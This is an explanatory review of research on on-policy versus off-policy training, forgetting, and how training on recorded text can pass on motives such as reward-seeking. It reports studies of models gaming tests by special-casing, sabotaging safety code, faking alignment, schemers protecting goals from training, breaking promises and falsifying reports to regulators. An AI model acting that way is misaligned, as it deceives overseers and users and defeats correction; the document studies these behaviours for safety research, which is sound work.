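A model that learns a new task often gets worse at old ones, which researchers call forgetting. *RL's Razor* (2025) argues that on-policy reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than imitation because it tends to find solutions close to what the model already does. Across several kinds of training, forgetting depended on how far the model had moved from its starting point, measured by KL divergence on the new task. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports an R² of 0.96 for this relationship, where 1 is a perfect fit.

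Suppose a model answers a question correctly in one style 30% of the time, correctly in a second style 1% of the time, and incorrectly otherwise. On-policy training mostly reinforces the first style, because most of the model's correct answers are in that style. If the model comes to use it always, its KL divergence from the original model is log(1/0.3), or about 1.2. If the model instead learns to copy a demonstrator who always uses the second style, the divergence is log(1/0.01), or about 4.6. Both trained models are always right, but the one that copied the demonstrator has changed much more.

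*Retaining by Doing* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by testing the components of reinforcement learning separately. The protection against forgetting came from on-policy data, not from a KL divergence penalty or the way the algorithm calculated advantages. Imitation could also keep forgetting low if the model generated new training answers at the start of each pass through the data. Answers generated only once, by the initial model, were not enough. They start out on-policy but become less so with every update, like the data in the experiment where a copy of a trained Atari agent deteriorated.

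This makes "on-policy" a matter of degree, and it fits the claim in *RL's Razor* that forgetting depends more on distance from the original model than on the choice of algorithm. By that reasoning, off-policy data need not cause much forgetting if its answers resemble the model's own. But the evidence is a strong correlation, and *RL's Razor* leaves open why larger shifts damage old abilities and whether the pattern holds for the largest models.

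It also did not test methods that keep generating data but train on it off-policy, such as asynchronous training and replay. The experiments on staleness give some reason to doubt these methods. In Li, Zhou and Lan's uncorrected stale runs, the model trained on answers generated by its own old weights, yet its KL divergence from an on-policy model was 345 times the divergence between two separate on-policy runs.

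## Does training on recorded text pass on the motives behind it?

A language model trained on another policy's text can pick up the reasons written there, and sometimes that policy's unstated tendencies. Besides the final answer, the text usually contains reasoning, a style and small statistical patterns. Training normally weights all tokens equally. If a response has 450 tokens of reasoning and 50 of code, 90% of the tokens the model trains on are reasoning, even if the reward depended only on the code.

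### Honest answers that teach a model to cheat

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, tested whether a model can learn to hack from examples that contain no hacks. They gave GPT-4o-mini short programming problems and the tests its code had to pass. One test for each problem was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by special-casing (returning the expected output for one particular input). A system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case, and with that prompt it hacked 28% of the time.

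The researchers generated ten responses to each problem, used another language model to reject the hacks, and checked the remaining responses by hand, catching two or three hacks that the model had missed. This left 146 responses, all with honest solutions. They then trained GPT-4o-mini on these responses with the system prompt removed, and tested it on new problems of the same kind.

After training on honest responses with the system prompt removed, the model hacked significantly more often than the original. Hacking fell in a control run that used the same responses but kept the prompt. The run without the prompt led to nearly as much hacking as a run that trained only on hacks and kept its prompt. This similarity is less striking because the prompt in the all-hacks run asked for hacking, and such prompts can limit what a model learns.

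The reasoning in the responses likely explains this. Half of the responses mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% identified one as wrong. One response included the idea of adding a condition to get around the faulty tests but still ended with the correct function.

Suppose a model discusses the tests in 10% of its responses, and hacks in 40% of those and 2% of the others, or about 6% overall. Training it on honest responses that often discuss the tests might cut both hacking rates by a quarter but raise the share of responses that discuss the tests to 50%. The model would then hack about 16% of the time. If it had discussed the tests in half of its responses before training, the same training would have reduced its hacking from 21% to 16%.

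The results for other models fit this account. Training on GPT-4o-mini's honest responses without the prompt increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked a lot. In every model, removing the prompt led to more hacking than keeping it. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had also found that training on synthetic documents that discussed whether Claude hacks, but didn't demonstrate hacking, could make models hack more or less.

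Azarbal and colleagues tested only this programming task and a multiple-choice version of it. They think the effect is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. But it means that a perfect filter on outcomes may not be enough if the text that passes it still contains reasoning about cheating.

### Traits with no visible trace

A reader can at least find reasoning about tests in the text, but *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model can also pass on a trait through text that seems unrelated to it. The researchers used a system prompt to tell GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls, then had it continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that was not a plain list of numbers and trained another copy of the model, without the prompt, on the remaining lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

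Harmful traits also passed from teacher to student. One teacher model, which had become broadly misaligned from learning to write insecure code, generated lists of numbers. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the rest gave misaligned answers to about 10% of open-ended questions, compared with less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers.

The effect generally disappeared when teacher and student came from different starting models. A small example shows why. Suppose a model has two weights, u and v, both initially 0. Its liking for owls depends on u, and its tendency to write sevens depends on u + v. Training a copy, the teacher, to like owls raises its u to 1, which also makes it write more sevens. If a student with the original weights then learns to write sevens as often as the teacher, its u and v rise equally until they add up to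 1. Its u ends at 0.5, so the student now likes owls, although it was trained only on numbers.

In a different model, the tendency to write sevens might depend on v − u. Matching the teacher's sevens would then raise v to 0.5 and lower u to −0.5, so the student's preference for owls weakens. Cloud and colleagues prove a general version of the first case. If teacher and student start with the same weights and the teacher has changed only slightly, then to a first approximation, a small training step on any of the teacher's outputs can't move the student away from the teacher.

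Subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from hidden signals in text written by a model with the same starting weights, could have explained the hacking result, since GPT-4o-mini had trained on its own text. To check, Azarbal and colleagues tried other models. The effect carried over to models with different starting weights, so it can't have been purely subliminal, but it was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, where a hidden signal may have added to it.

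### Asking for the behaviour you don't want

Removing a prompt that encouraged hacking made hacking carry over to ordinary use. Inoculation prompting does roughly the reverse. A developer who has to train on text with an unwanted trait adds an instruction asking for that trait during training, then leaves it out when people use the model. Two groups tested the idea at about the same time, and both called their papers *Inoculation Prompting*.

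Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training taught the model both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to answer in English, often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish but almost never used capitals.

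One study examined emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault makes a model misbehave much more widely. It used three datasets, containing insecure code, reward hacking, and odd tastes in art and music. With all three, adding a sentence that told the model it was a malicious, evil assistant greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour. The models still learned the narrow habit. For example, a model trained on insecure code still wrote insecure code, perhaps because the instruction described malice in general and not faulty code.

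A simple model shows how this could work. Two weights together determine the log-odds of hacking. One is active for every prompt and the other only when the added instruction is present. Suppose the model hacks 1% of the time on ordinary prompts, and developers train it on hacks until it hacks 99% of the time in training.

Without an added instruction, only the general weight can change, so the model ends up hacking 99% of the time on ordinary prompts. With an instruction that has no initial effect on hacking, both weights rise equally, and hacking on ordinary prompts reaches 50%. If the instruction already makes the model hack 90% of the time, there is much less left to learn, and hacking on ordinary prompts rises only to about 3%.

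Tan and colleagues tested this explanation with an instruction that meant nothing at first. After they taught a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, "You are Bob" worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish. The equivalent instruction for a second character, Alice, who wrote in capitals, worked less well, so a learned association doesn't guarantee strong protection.

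### How far the protection goes

One experiment in Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, trained Qwen-2-7B only on programs that passed a visible test by returning a fixed value. All four instructions that asked for this kind of cheating made the model cheat less after training, and two of them left it writing correct programs more often than before training. Apparently it had learned to follow the format and write valid code without picking up as much of the cheating. Unrelated instructions, such as one not to use C#, did much worse.

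In four comparisons, the instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training also tended to protect better against it. The correlations were 0.57 for hacking in the model Mixtral, 0.57 for agreeing with users' wrong answers, 0.69 for toxic replies and 0.90 for a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. Qwen-2-7B doesn't fit this pattern. None of the instructions made it hack before training, yet they still protected it. Small changes in wording also mattered. Telling a model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct protected it much better than telling it to "respond as if" it was.

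An inoculated model may still show the trait under other prompts. Tan and colleagues found that a system prompt about code security could bring out broad misalignment in an inoculated model, although the prompt didn't ask for it. Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation made two of the six models they tested more willing to follow requests for the bad behaviour. Preliminary experiments in two settings also suggested that longer training weakens the protection.

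### Which policy wrote the text?

Whether these methods are off-policy depends on the weights and on the prompts used to write the text and to train on it. The table compares four arrangements.

| Method | Prompt when the text was written | Prompt in training | Is the text on-policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect-labels experiment | Encourages hacking | Ordinary | No |
| Inoculation on a fixed dataset | Varies, and the author may be another model | Asks for the bad behaviour | Usually not |
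| Inoculation during reinforcement learning | Permits or requests hacking | The same | Yes, for the first update |
| Recontextualisation | Ordinary, or discourages hacking | Permits hacking | No |

Recontextualisation means changing the prompt between writing a response and training on it. When it is used as a safety method, the model writes under a prompt that discourages bad behaviour and is then trained as if the prompt had allowed it. Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2025) report in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* that this reduced four kinds of misbehaviour that a flawed reward would have reinforced, including lying to users, agreeing with them too readily and special-casing code.

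The mismatch between the prompt used to generate responses and the prompt used in training distinguishes this method from inoculation during reinforcement learning. An exact importance ratio between the two prompts would remove this difference by making the average update the same as if the model had written under the permissive prompt. Without the ratio, training uses the more careful responses that the discouraging prompt produced. But a model that hacks despite an instruction not to may also write reasoning about breaking rules, and the reward would reinforce that reasoning along with the hack.

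### Inoculation during reinforcement learning

In the best-known test in a realistic setting, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on programming environments that the company had used for real models (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, 2025). Once the model learned to hack, it also began to reason about faking good behaviour and to sabotage safety research code. Telling the model in a line of the system prompt that hacking was acceptable reduced the final misalignment by 75–90%, although the model still hacked more than 99% of the time in training.

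Here the prompt mostly changed what the model learned from hacking, not whether it hacked. *Vili Kohonen's Shortform* argues that this is the proper use of inoculation, and that developers should not rely on it to reduce hacking. A prompt that requests hacks makes the model find and practise more of them. Recontextualisation avoids this problem.

*Steering RL Training*, a comparison of ways to prevent hacking, supports some of that caution. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let the model replace the function testing its code. Ordinary training raised hacking from almost 0% to 79%. Inoculation protected inconsistently, with some runs hacking little after the prompt was removed and others learning the hack almost completely. The prompt that protected best also reduced programming ability the most. The study did not measure broader misalignment, so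 it doesn't contradict Anthropic's result.

The same study includes a reinforcement-learning counterpart to the perfect-labels experiment, in which the researchers used a perfect detector to drop every successful hack from the training data in one set of runs. The final models still hacked 0.9% of the time, and attempts to replace the test function kept increasing because a response could include one alongside a correct program. Penalising the hacks instead of dropping them kept hacking near 0%. The effect was much smaller than in GPT-4o-mini, and it involved visible actions as well as reasoning.

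### Exploring motives as well as actions

Some safety researchers argue more broadly from these results that a model tries out different motives as well as different actions during reinforcement learning. It might attempt a broken programming task because it wants to help, because it wants a high score or because it enjoys beating the system. All three motives could lead to the same program and earn the same reward, so training may strengthen whichever one happened to accompany that program.

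A motive here means a high-level feature inside the network that helps produce behaviour and stays fairly constant across situations. The term doesn't imply that the model feels anything. Developers could influence which motives arise by changing the prompts, filtering out some responses, adjusting the network's internal activity, or letting the model report a broken task instead of exploiting it.

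The main argument for changing only why a model takes an action is that this needn't reduce its reward. If developers block a high-reward action, training pushes the model to find a way around the block. If they change only the motive, the model has less to gain from getting around the change. The weakness is that training might leave the model with a flattering account of itself while something else drives its behaviour. The proposal's supporters also concede that no existing experiment cleanly separates the effect of exploring motives from the effect of exploring actions.

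### A spillway for reward hacking

Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes choosing the motive in advance. Before reinforcement learning begins, developers would give the model a mild desire to score well on its current task. This motivation is named after a dam's spillway, which safely releases excess water. If a flawed reward later reinforced a hack, the update would ideally strengthen this desire rather than a wish for power or a general habit of deceit.

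The desire should also be easy to satisfy. When people use the model, the developer tells it that it will get the maximum score whatever it does. If the model believes this, it has no reason to hack for a higher score, and its other motives can guide it. This assumes that the model still has good motives after training, alongside the desire for a high score.

Redwood offers the spillway partly as a backup for inoculation. If every training prompt recommends hacking, a model gains nothing by reading the prompt. Training may therefore favour a network that ignores the prompt and always hacks, which would defeat the purpose of inoculation. But a spillway could also lead to more hacking, crowd out better motives, or make the model better at planning around its training. It also doesn't help with reflexive hacks, which the model performs automatically in certain situations without wanting a score.

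*Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"* tested the idea on Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers first trained the model on synthetic documents about a fictional assistant with this desire. To warm-start it, they then trained it on responses to 200 problems in which the assistant had no promised score and chose to hack. Finally, they ran reinforcement learning on 93 programming problems with faulty tests. The table shows how often the models hacked on ten new problems, where the spillway models were told that their score was already guaranteed.

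| Method | Hacking on new problems |
|---|---|
| Spillway with the warm-start | About 10% |
| Spillway without the warm-start | About 100% |
| Best inoculation prompt that requested hacking in general | About 50% |
| Inoculation prompt that described the exact hack | About 0% |

The comparison gives the spillway an advantage, because the inoculated models got no extra training beforehand. The warm-start also used the same kind of hack that the model later encountered in reinforcement learning. A developer who knew about the hack in advance could often detect and penalise it instead.

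It is also unclear how much the model's behaviour depended on the intended motive. After the warm-start, it already hacked about 40% of the time when it had no guaranteed score, and almost never when it had one. The model therefore had less left to learn from reinforcement learning, which would reduce the spillover in much the same way as a strong inoculation prompt. A desire for a high score also doesn't explain why, without the guarantee, the model hacked even on simple problems with correct tests, where an honest program would have earned full marks.

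### Stated reasons and the computations behind them

When a model writes that it wants to pass the tests, that sentence may not describe what produced its code, which affects how to read the perfect-labels experiment. Turner called the result a win for the idea that reward reinforces the computations that led to it, and quoted the 2022 sentence, though the later note had withdrawn its general form. A reply to the post distinguished the claim that training on a line of reasoning makes that reasoning more common from the claim that it strengthens the internal process that originally wrote it. The experiment clearly supports the first claim, but the gradient only has to make the recorded words more likely, and strengthening a different internal process might do that more easily.

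As with the robot that learned from a person's actions, training could not have reinforced the whole process that produced the text. Hacking increased in both models, even though the system prompt that had encouraged GPT-4o-mini to think about the tests was absent during training and GPT-4o had not written the text.

Stated reasons can spread to a model with different weights. In subliminal learning, tendencies can also spread without being stated if the student and teacher start from similar weights. A student trained on the teacher's lists of numbers moves towards the teacher, although the numbers contain no motive. Neither result shows that the reasoning a model writes after training causes it to hack.

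Some experiments come closer to testing that. In a variant of the spillway experiment, the warm-start trained the model only on the assistant's reasoning and not on the code that followed. The model hacked only slightly more in the final test than it did with the full version, so most of the benefit seems to have come from the written reasoning. In a follow-up to *Steering RL Training*, a researcher prompted the untrained model to write deceptive hacks, then trained it on them without reinforcement learning. Afterwards, a probe that reads a signal for deception from the network's internal activity responded less strongly to hacks. The model also endorsed replacing the tests in 10 of 20 quiz questions, up from 6. The change therefore appeared in the network's internal activity as well as in what the model said about itself.

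The perfect-labels experiment lacks an obvious control in which the model is trained on the honest programs with the reasoning removed. If hacking no longer rose, the increase would depend on the written reasoning. If it still rose, the programs themselves would have to contain some trace of the prompt. Azarbal and colleagues agreed that this would be a valuable test. To find out whether the trained model's own reasoning causes its later hacks, researchers would also need to edit that reasoning, for example by deleting a plan to special-case the tests before the model writes its code, and see whether the hacks disappear.

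## Does off-policy training make reward-seeking more or less likely?

Off-policy training can make reward-seeking more or less likely, depending mainly on whose behaviour the data records. An agent that learns only from its own actions must reason about the grader in some of its attempts, and benefit from doing so, before reward can reinforce that reasoning. Recorded data can include such reasoning from the start or leave it out. Most of the debate about reward-seeking has been about algorithms, though, and much of it began with replies to Turner's 2022 post.

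### Which algorithms does Turner's account cover?

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that training should favour reward-seeking. Once a system understands the world well, it will tend to earn more by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, and gradient descent tends to find policies that earn more. He doubts that limited exploration would prevent this, because unless the reward matches the task perfectly, ordinary experience will already include cases where the two approaches earn different amounts.

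Turner replied that selecting for something doesn't always produce an agent that aims at it. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but people don't simply try to leave as many as possible. Christiano thinks people do want grandchildren fairly strongly, and would want them more under further selection. Christiano also pictured training as a search for policies that get a lot of reward. Turner accepted this for plain policy gradients but not for DQN, which fits its estimates to whatever is in the replay buffer. The buffer's contents depend on what earlier versions of the agent chose to do.

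Lawrence Chan, who also works on alignment, uses DQN to make almost the opposite point. Chan notes that DQN and the Go-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero, the most celebrated systems of the mid-2010s, all had a component that looked for the actions scoring highest on a learned objective. Chan says this made it reasonable at the time to imagine advanced AI as maximising reward, but that the guess turned out wrong for language models, since nearly everyone trains them with policy gradients. The two views of DQN are compatible, because Turner was describing how it learns and Chan how it acts.

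On-policy algorithms can also have the maximising component that Chan presents as a feature of some off-policy algorithms. Sarsa, for example, normally picks the action with the highest estimated value, as Q-learning does.

| | Acts by comparing estimated returns | Acts directly from a policy |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | Sarsa | REINFORCE, PPO |
| Off-policy | Q-learning, DQN | Off-PAC, DPO |

Turner's 2023 note limits the post to model-free policy-gradient methods, which belong in the right-hand column. Knowing whether a method is off-policy is therefore not enough to tell whether Turner's account applies to it.

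Other replies point out that even an agent in the left-hand column pursues a learned value rather than reward itself. In the five-cell corridor, suppose an engineer changes the program so that the top cell gives a reward of 1 and the bottom cell gives none. A Q-learning agent whose weights no longer change will keep going down. Telling it about the new rule would make no difference, because its network has no input for information about how the reward works. Turner accepts, however, that a program optimises reward if most of its power comes from searching through future states and scoring them with an explicit reward rule.

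Policy gradients can also produce an agent that responds to reward. One critic of Turner's post describes a network that chooses between two levers, one of which gives a reward of 1 and the other 0. After training with REINFORCE, a simple network with no memory always pulls the lever that was rewarded during training, even if someone later swaps the rewards. A recurrent network that receives its past rewards as input can learn a rule for using evidence about reward, which lets it switch levers after about five failures in a row with no further change to its weights.

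The recurrent network could learn the same rule off-policy. If it learns to predict the choices in recordings of another agent that switches levers after five failures, it has to learn when to switch. This would be true whether or not the training program gave the recordings any reward, as long as the network's inputs include information about reward, as they do for return-conditioned policies.

Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, thinks the important division is between online and offline learning. Pope blames the instability of online learning for most results that resemble reward hacking, such as the boat-racing agent that learned a degenerate way of playing *CoastRunners*. Offline learning is surprisingly robust to a badly specified reward. The main evidence is that hopper agents stayed upright even when trained with the wrong rewards. But this evidence is about reward hacking,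 not reward-seeking. If the data comes from an agent that reasons about its grader, an offline learner that stays close to the data will pick up that reasoning.

### Selection when someone else chose the action

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) generalizes Christiano's argument. It describes a network as a collection of cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence its actions. A pattern might be narrow, like the one that makes Turner's robot grab trash when it sees it, or broad, like choosing whatever seems likely to be rewarded. Training selects a pattern to the extent that the actions it causes increase its influence. To predict which patterns will last, Mallen and Shlegeris draw a causal graph that runs from the agent's actions, through reward, to the influence each pattern has when people use the model.

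If training selects only for reward, several different sets of motives do equally well. A reward-seeker wants the reward itself. A schemer has some other long-term goal, and earns reward so that training doesn't remove that goal. A kludge is a combination of narrower drives, such as passing tests in one setting and flattering the user in another, that together earn as much reward. Which of these training produces then depends on what Mallen and Shlegeris call implicit priors, including what the model learned in pretraining and how simple each motive is to represent. They expect reward to be an important influence but not an overriding one, since many current models probably finish training without trying hacks that would have been rewarded.

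They also give a reason to expect training to favour broad motives over narrow ones. A model facing an unfamiliar kind of task has no specialised habit for it, but may still be able to work out what would score well. Training then strengthens whatever process worked that out. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* likewise suggests that a widely applicable pattern may have an advantage because training reinforces it in more situations.

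All of this assumes that the patterns being reinforced caused the actions that earned the reward, but in off-policy training they may not have. If a pattern in the learner makes a rewarded action in the recorded data more likely, the update can strengthen that pattern even if it would not have earned a reward by itself. A clumsy tendency to reason about the grader could grow because a more skilful agent's recordings contain similar reasoning. Conversely, an effective tendency can stay weak because no agent in the data shows it.

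Off-policy data also gives an agent less control over what it learns. Turner describes an agent that has always received a reward of 1 for raspberries and now faces a maze with a blueberry worth 100 at the end. If the agent can foresee that eating the blueberry would make it pursue blueberries, it can stay out of the maze, and on-policy training will never make that change. One critic replied that an agent able to predict the update could also predict the reward, and would seek it. A further reply was that such an agent's learned values still steer its choices and may favour raspberries.

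An agent that stays out of the maze can still be trained to value entering it if the replay buffer contains other agents' trips through it. With a discount of 0.9 and a maze five moves long, Q-learning on those trips would assign entering a value of about 66, well above that of a raspberry. Avoiding the maze would therefore fail both for an honest agent trying not to become a reward-seeker and for a schemer trying to protect a harmful goal. The schemer might still influence training if its own actions supply part of the data.

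### A toy model, with someone else's data

*Physics of RL*, a 2026 post, turns the selection argument into a small mathematical model. It sorts each rollout into one of two kinds, depending on whether the agent reasons about wanting reward and acts on that reasoning. If a fraction p of rollouts are reward-seeking, the expected reward is

p · R(seeking) + (1 − p) · R(not seeking)

Here R(seeking) is the average reward of the reward-seeking rollouts, and R(not seeking) is the average reward of the rest. The post treats reward-seeking and ordinary behavior as two skills, each of which improves faster the more often the agent uses it. In a single environment, reward-seeking can take over because it works better from the start and the ordinary skill catches up too slowly. It can also start out equally effective and take over because it improves faster.

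When an agent trains in many environments, what it learns in one can carry over to others. *Physics of RL* argues that if reward-seeking transfers at least as well as ordinary task skills, and helps on average, then more varied training favours it. In simulations with up to 10,000 environments, the rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more variety it needed before it dominated. The post acknowledges several simplifications, including the assumption that getting better at a task without reasoning about reward doesn't help an agent that does reason about it. This is unlikely to be true of a real model, which needs to know how to program whatever its motives.

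The post doesn't consider data from other policies, but the policy-gradient arithmetic from earlier can extend the model to them. In this illustration, reward-seeking starts at 1% of rollouts and earns 0.8 on average, while other rollouts earn 0.5. The log-odds of seeking is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and a REINFORCE update without a baseline pushes on it as follows:

On-policy: 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.99 − 0.99 × 0.5 × 0.01 ≈ 0.003

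Recorded data, half of it reward-seeking: 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.99 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.01 ≈ 0.39

Recorded data, none of it reward-seeking: −1 × 0.5 × 0.01 = −0.005

Training on the half-and-half data reinforces reward-seeking about 130 times as strongly as training on the agent's own data. With a step size of 1, reward-seeking would reach half of all rollouts after 17 average updates, compared with about 360 on-policy. Training on the data without any reward-seeking makes the behavior even rarer, although it would have been rewarded.

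The table adds the opposite case, in which reward-seeking earns 0.5 and everything else earns 0.8. It also includes two ways of adjusting the update.

| Training data and rule | Push if seeking pays | Push if seeking costs |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | +0.003 | −0.003 |
| Half seeking, uncorrected | +0.39 | +0.24 |
| None seeking, uncorrected | −0.005 | −0.008 |
| Half seeking, with importance ratio | +0.003 | −0.003 |
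| Half seeking, average reward subtracted | +0.075 | −0.075 |
| None seeking, average reward subtracted | 0 | 0 |

Without a correction, training on the half-and-half data makes reward-seeking more common even when seeking lowers the agent's reward. The share of rollouts with seeking settles at 62% if seeking raises reward and 38% if it lowers reward, whereas on-policy training would eventually bring it to 100% or 0%, respectively. As before, an importance ratio restores the slow on-policy result. Subtracting the average reward makes training increase seeking when it raises reward and decrease it when it lowers reward, but the updates are still 25 times as strong as in on-policy training.

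How much the reward matters therefore depends on the training rule. GRPO subtracts the average reward of each group, so training would make recorded hacks that scored below that average less likely. Plain imitation doesn't adjust for reward. Developers who fine-tune a model on demonstrations before reinforcement learning usually weight every demonstration equally, so any reasoning about the grader in those demonstrations becomes more common in the model, whether or not it helped.

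If imitation first raises reward-seeking from 1% to 10%, later on-policy training needs only about 44 average updates to bring it to 50%, instead of 360. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls this kind of effect "rich-get-richer", because the solution a model reaches can depend on which strategies it tries first. In *Physics of RL*, extra practice would also make reward-seeking more skilful, and half-and-half data would give it 50 times as much practice as the agent's own rollouts.

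The numbers depend heavily on sorting rollouts into just two kinds, but reward-seeking is not an action that a recording can show. A recording contains only behaviour and perhaps some written reasoning.

### One action, two explanations

Suppose a recorded programmer fixes a bug and all the tests pass. Two features in the learner might favour writing the same fix. One responds to the bug, and the other represents a belief that the grader will run the tests. If their activities are 1 and 0.1, the update gives the first feature ten times as much credit, as in the earlier examples. In a model whose reasoning often concerns grading, the activities might be 1 and 0.8, and the same recording would strengthen the second feature eight times as much as in the first model. The same data could therefore make one model more of a reward-seeker and have little effect on another.

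Recordings can separate the two explanations if they include cases where the explanations lead to different actions. When a test is wrong, a programmer who cares about the task writes the correct function and fails, while one who wants the grader's approval makes the test pass. If most recorded responses are of the first kind, and training rewards or imitates them, features that track the grader predict the recorded actions less well than features that track the task. But honest answers can still contain reasoning about tests, and training on that reasoning was apparently enough to increase hacking in GPT-4o-mini.

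Agents that act the same way can also be seeking different kinds of reward. Redwood Research distinguishes an agent that wants high reward for the whole episode from one that wants a high return on its current action alone. In language models, a single reward usually arrives at the end, so the two behave identically. But training programs often clip the update for each action separately, which may give actions within an episode slightly different incentives. This could matter more off-policy, since clipping applies more often as the learner and the behaviour policy diverge. Redwood thinks an agent that cares about one action at a time might be less likely to seize power, because that is hard to do with a single action.

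Researchers can look for the grader's influence inside a model. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 represents more and less hackable environments differently, and that this difference grew during training. Steering the model's internal activity against its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training, so at least some of its rewarded actions depended on that representation. Researchers can also change a model's beliefs about the grader to find out how far its behaviour depends on them.

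### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. The researchers train two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles, memos and academic papers. One copy reads that an automatic grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, and that users prefer ordinary loops. The other reads the reverse. The researchers then give both copies programming tasks and compare how often they use comprehensions. If the first copy uses them 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap in the grader's favour is 50 percentage points.

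An earlier version, in which the documents described only one party's preference, didn't work. A model that learned what the grader wanted might assume that users wanted it too. In one case, the researchers had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership. When it read that European law required comprehensions, it concluded that the leadership must support the law. Describing two parties with opposing preferences prevents this inference.

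Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be simpler, but models often recognise this as a test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, describes a model that followed a grader's preference given in its prompt. A user asked for a random odd number, stray text suggested that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. Other models treated the stated preference as a trap and did what users wanted, because they thought a grader would reward that.

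The documents describe what each party prefers but never show an AI system acting on those preferences. A model therefore has to act on the new belief to produce the gap, rather than just imitate behaviour in the documents.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint to test three matters of programming style and every pairing of four parties (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law). Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the gaps in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints, while the gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The growth was clear in two of the four main task sets and mixed in the other two.

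Another experiment tested whether a model would keep a promise, a more serious matter than style. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without it. In the documents, the grader and OpenAI's leadership held opposite views on whether honesty or finishing the task mattered more. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise.

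| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate, so most of the change came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. The checkpoint then became much more honest, apparently because it expected to be graded on honesty. Results were similar on a second task, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators.

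Reading the models' written reasoning would have been a poor substitute for this measurement. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the two checkpoints reasoned explicitly about graders at nearly the same rate, in 30% to 32% of responses, but their sensitivity to beliefs about the grader differed far more.

The next comparison used two models that had learned to cheat by editing tests when Redwood trained them with reinforcement learning on programming tasks. In the version of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original model. In the version of Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points, compared with 2 in the original. Redwood had independently formed the impression that the gpt-oss model had the stronger tendency to hack. The documents didn't mention editing tests, so the larger gaps suggest that at least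 the gpt-oss model had learned something broader than how to edit tests.

These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, though the o3 result comes from a single training run. Training on invented documents could also have side effects that differ between models. Højmark and colleagues tested several other explanations for the trend, such as later checkpoints absorbing the documents better, and found that none adequately explained it.

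The experiments also show that recorded text can affect reward-seeking even if it contains no examples of it. To act on a belief about the grader, a model needs both the belief and a tendency to act on it. The late o3 checkpoint had the tendency, and a set of documents with no rewards attached changed its belief, which changed how often it kept its word.

### Teaching the tendency from recordings

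To check their method on models whose motives they knew, Højmark and colleagues also used recorded data to train reward-seeking directly. They told gpt-oss-120b to act on behalf of the grader in a workspace with many conflicting requests, and kept only the rollouts in which it did what the grader preferred. They then removed the instruction, had the model rewrite its reasoning so that pleasing the grader seemed to be its own goal, and fine-tuned another copy on the edited rollouts. This data is off-policy in the same way as the earlier altered-prompt examples.

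On short Python tasks, with the grader's preference for comprehensions set against the users' preference for loops, the gaps were as follows.

| Version of gpt-oss-120b | Gap in the grader's favour |
|---|---|
| Original | 29 points |
| Fine-tuned on edited recordings of grader-pleasing | 81 points |
| Trained by reinforcement learning, learned to hack | 83 points |

By this measure, imitating recordings increased reward-seeking about as much as reinforcement learning did, but the two methods may have changed the network in different ways. The motive was explicit in the recordings, whereas the hacking model had to learn it through reward. Højmark and colleagues suspect that their small fine-tuning datasets taught surface patterns more than deep preferences.

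When the same recipe used recordings of a model pleasing users, the fine-tuned copy moved towards users on the same measure. It didn't move far enough to overcome the original model's leaning towards the grader, and it still favoured the grader slightly on three of the four sets of tasks. The toy model would also suggest that the data determines which way the model moves, while its starting tendency affects how far it gets.

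### An experiment that would vary the data

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of off-policy data. The o3 checkpoints differ in how long they were trained, and the versions of gpt-oss-120b differ in method, tasks and written reasoning. No study seems to have measured reward-seeking while varying only how off-policy the training data was.

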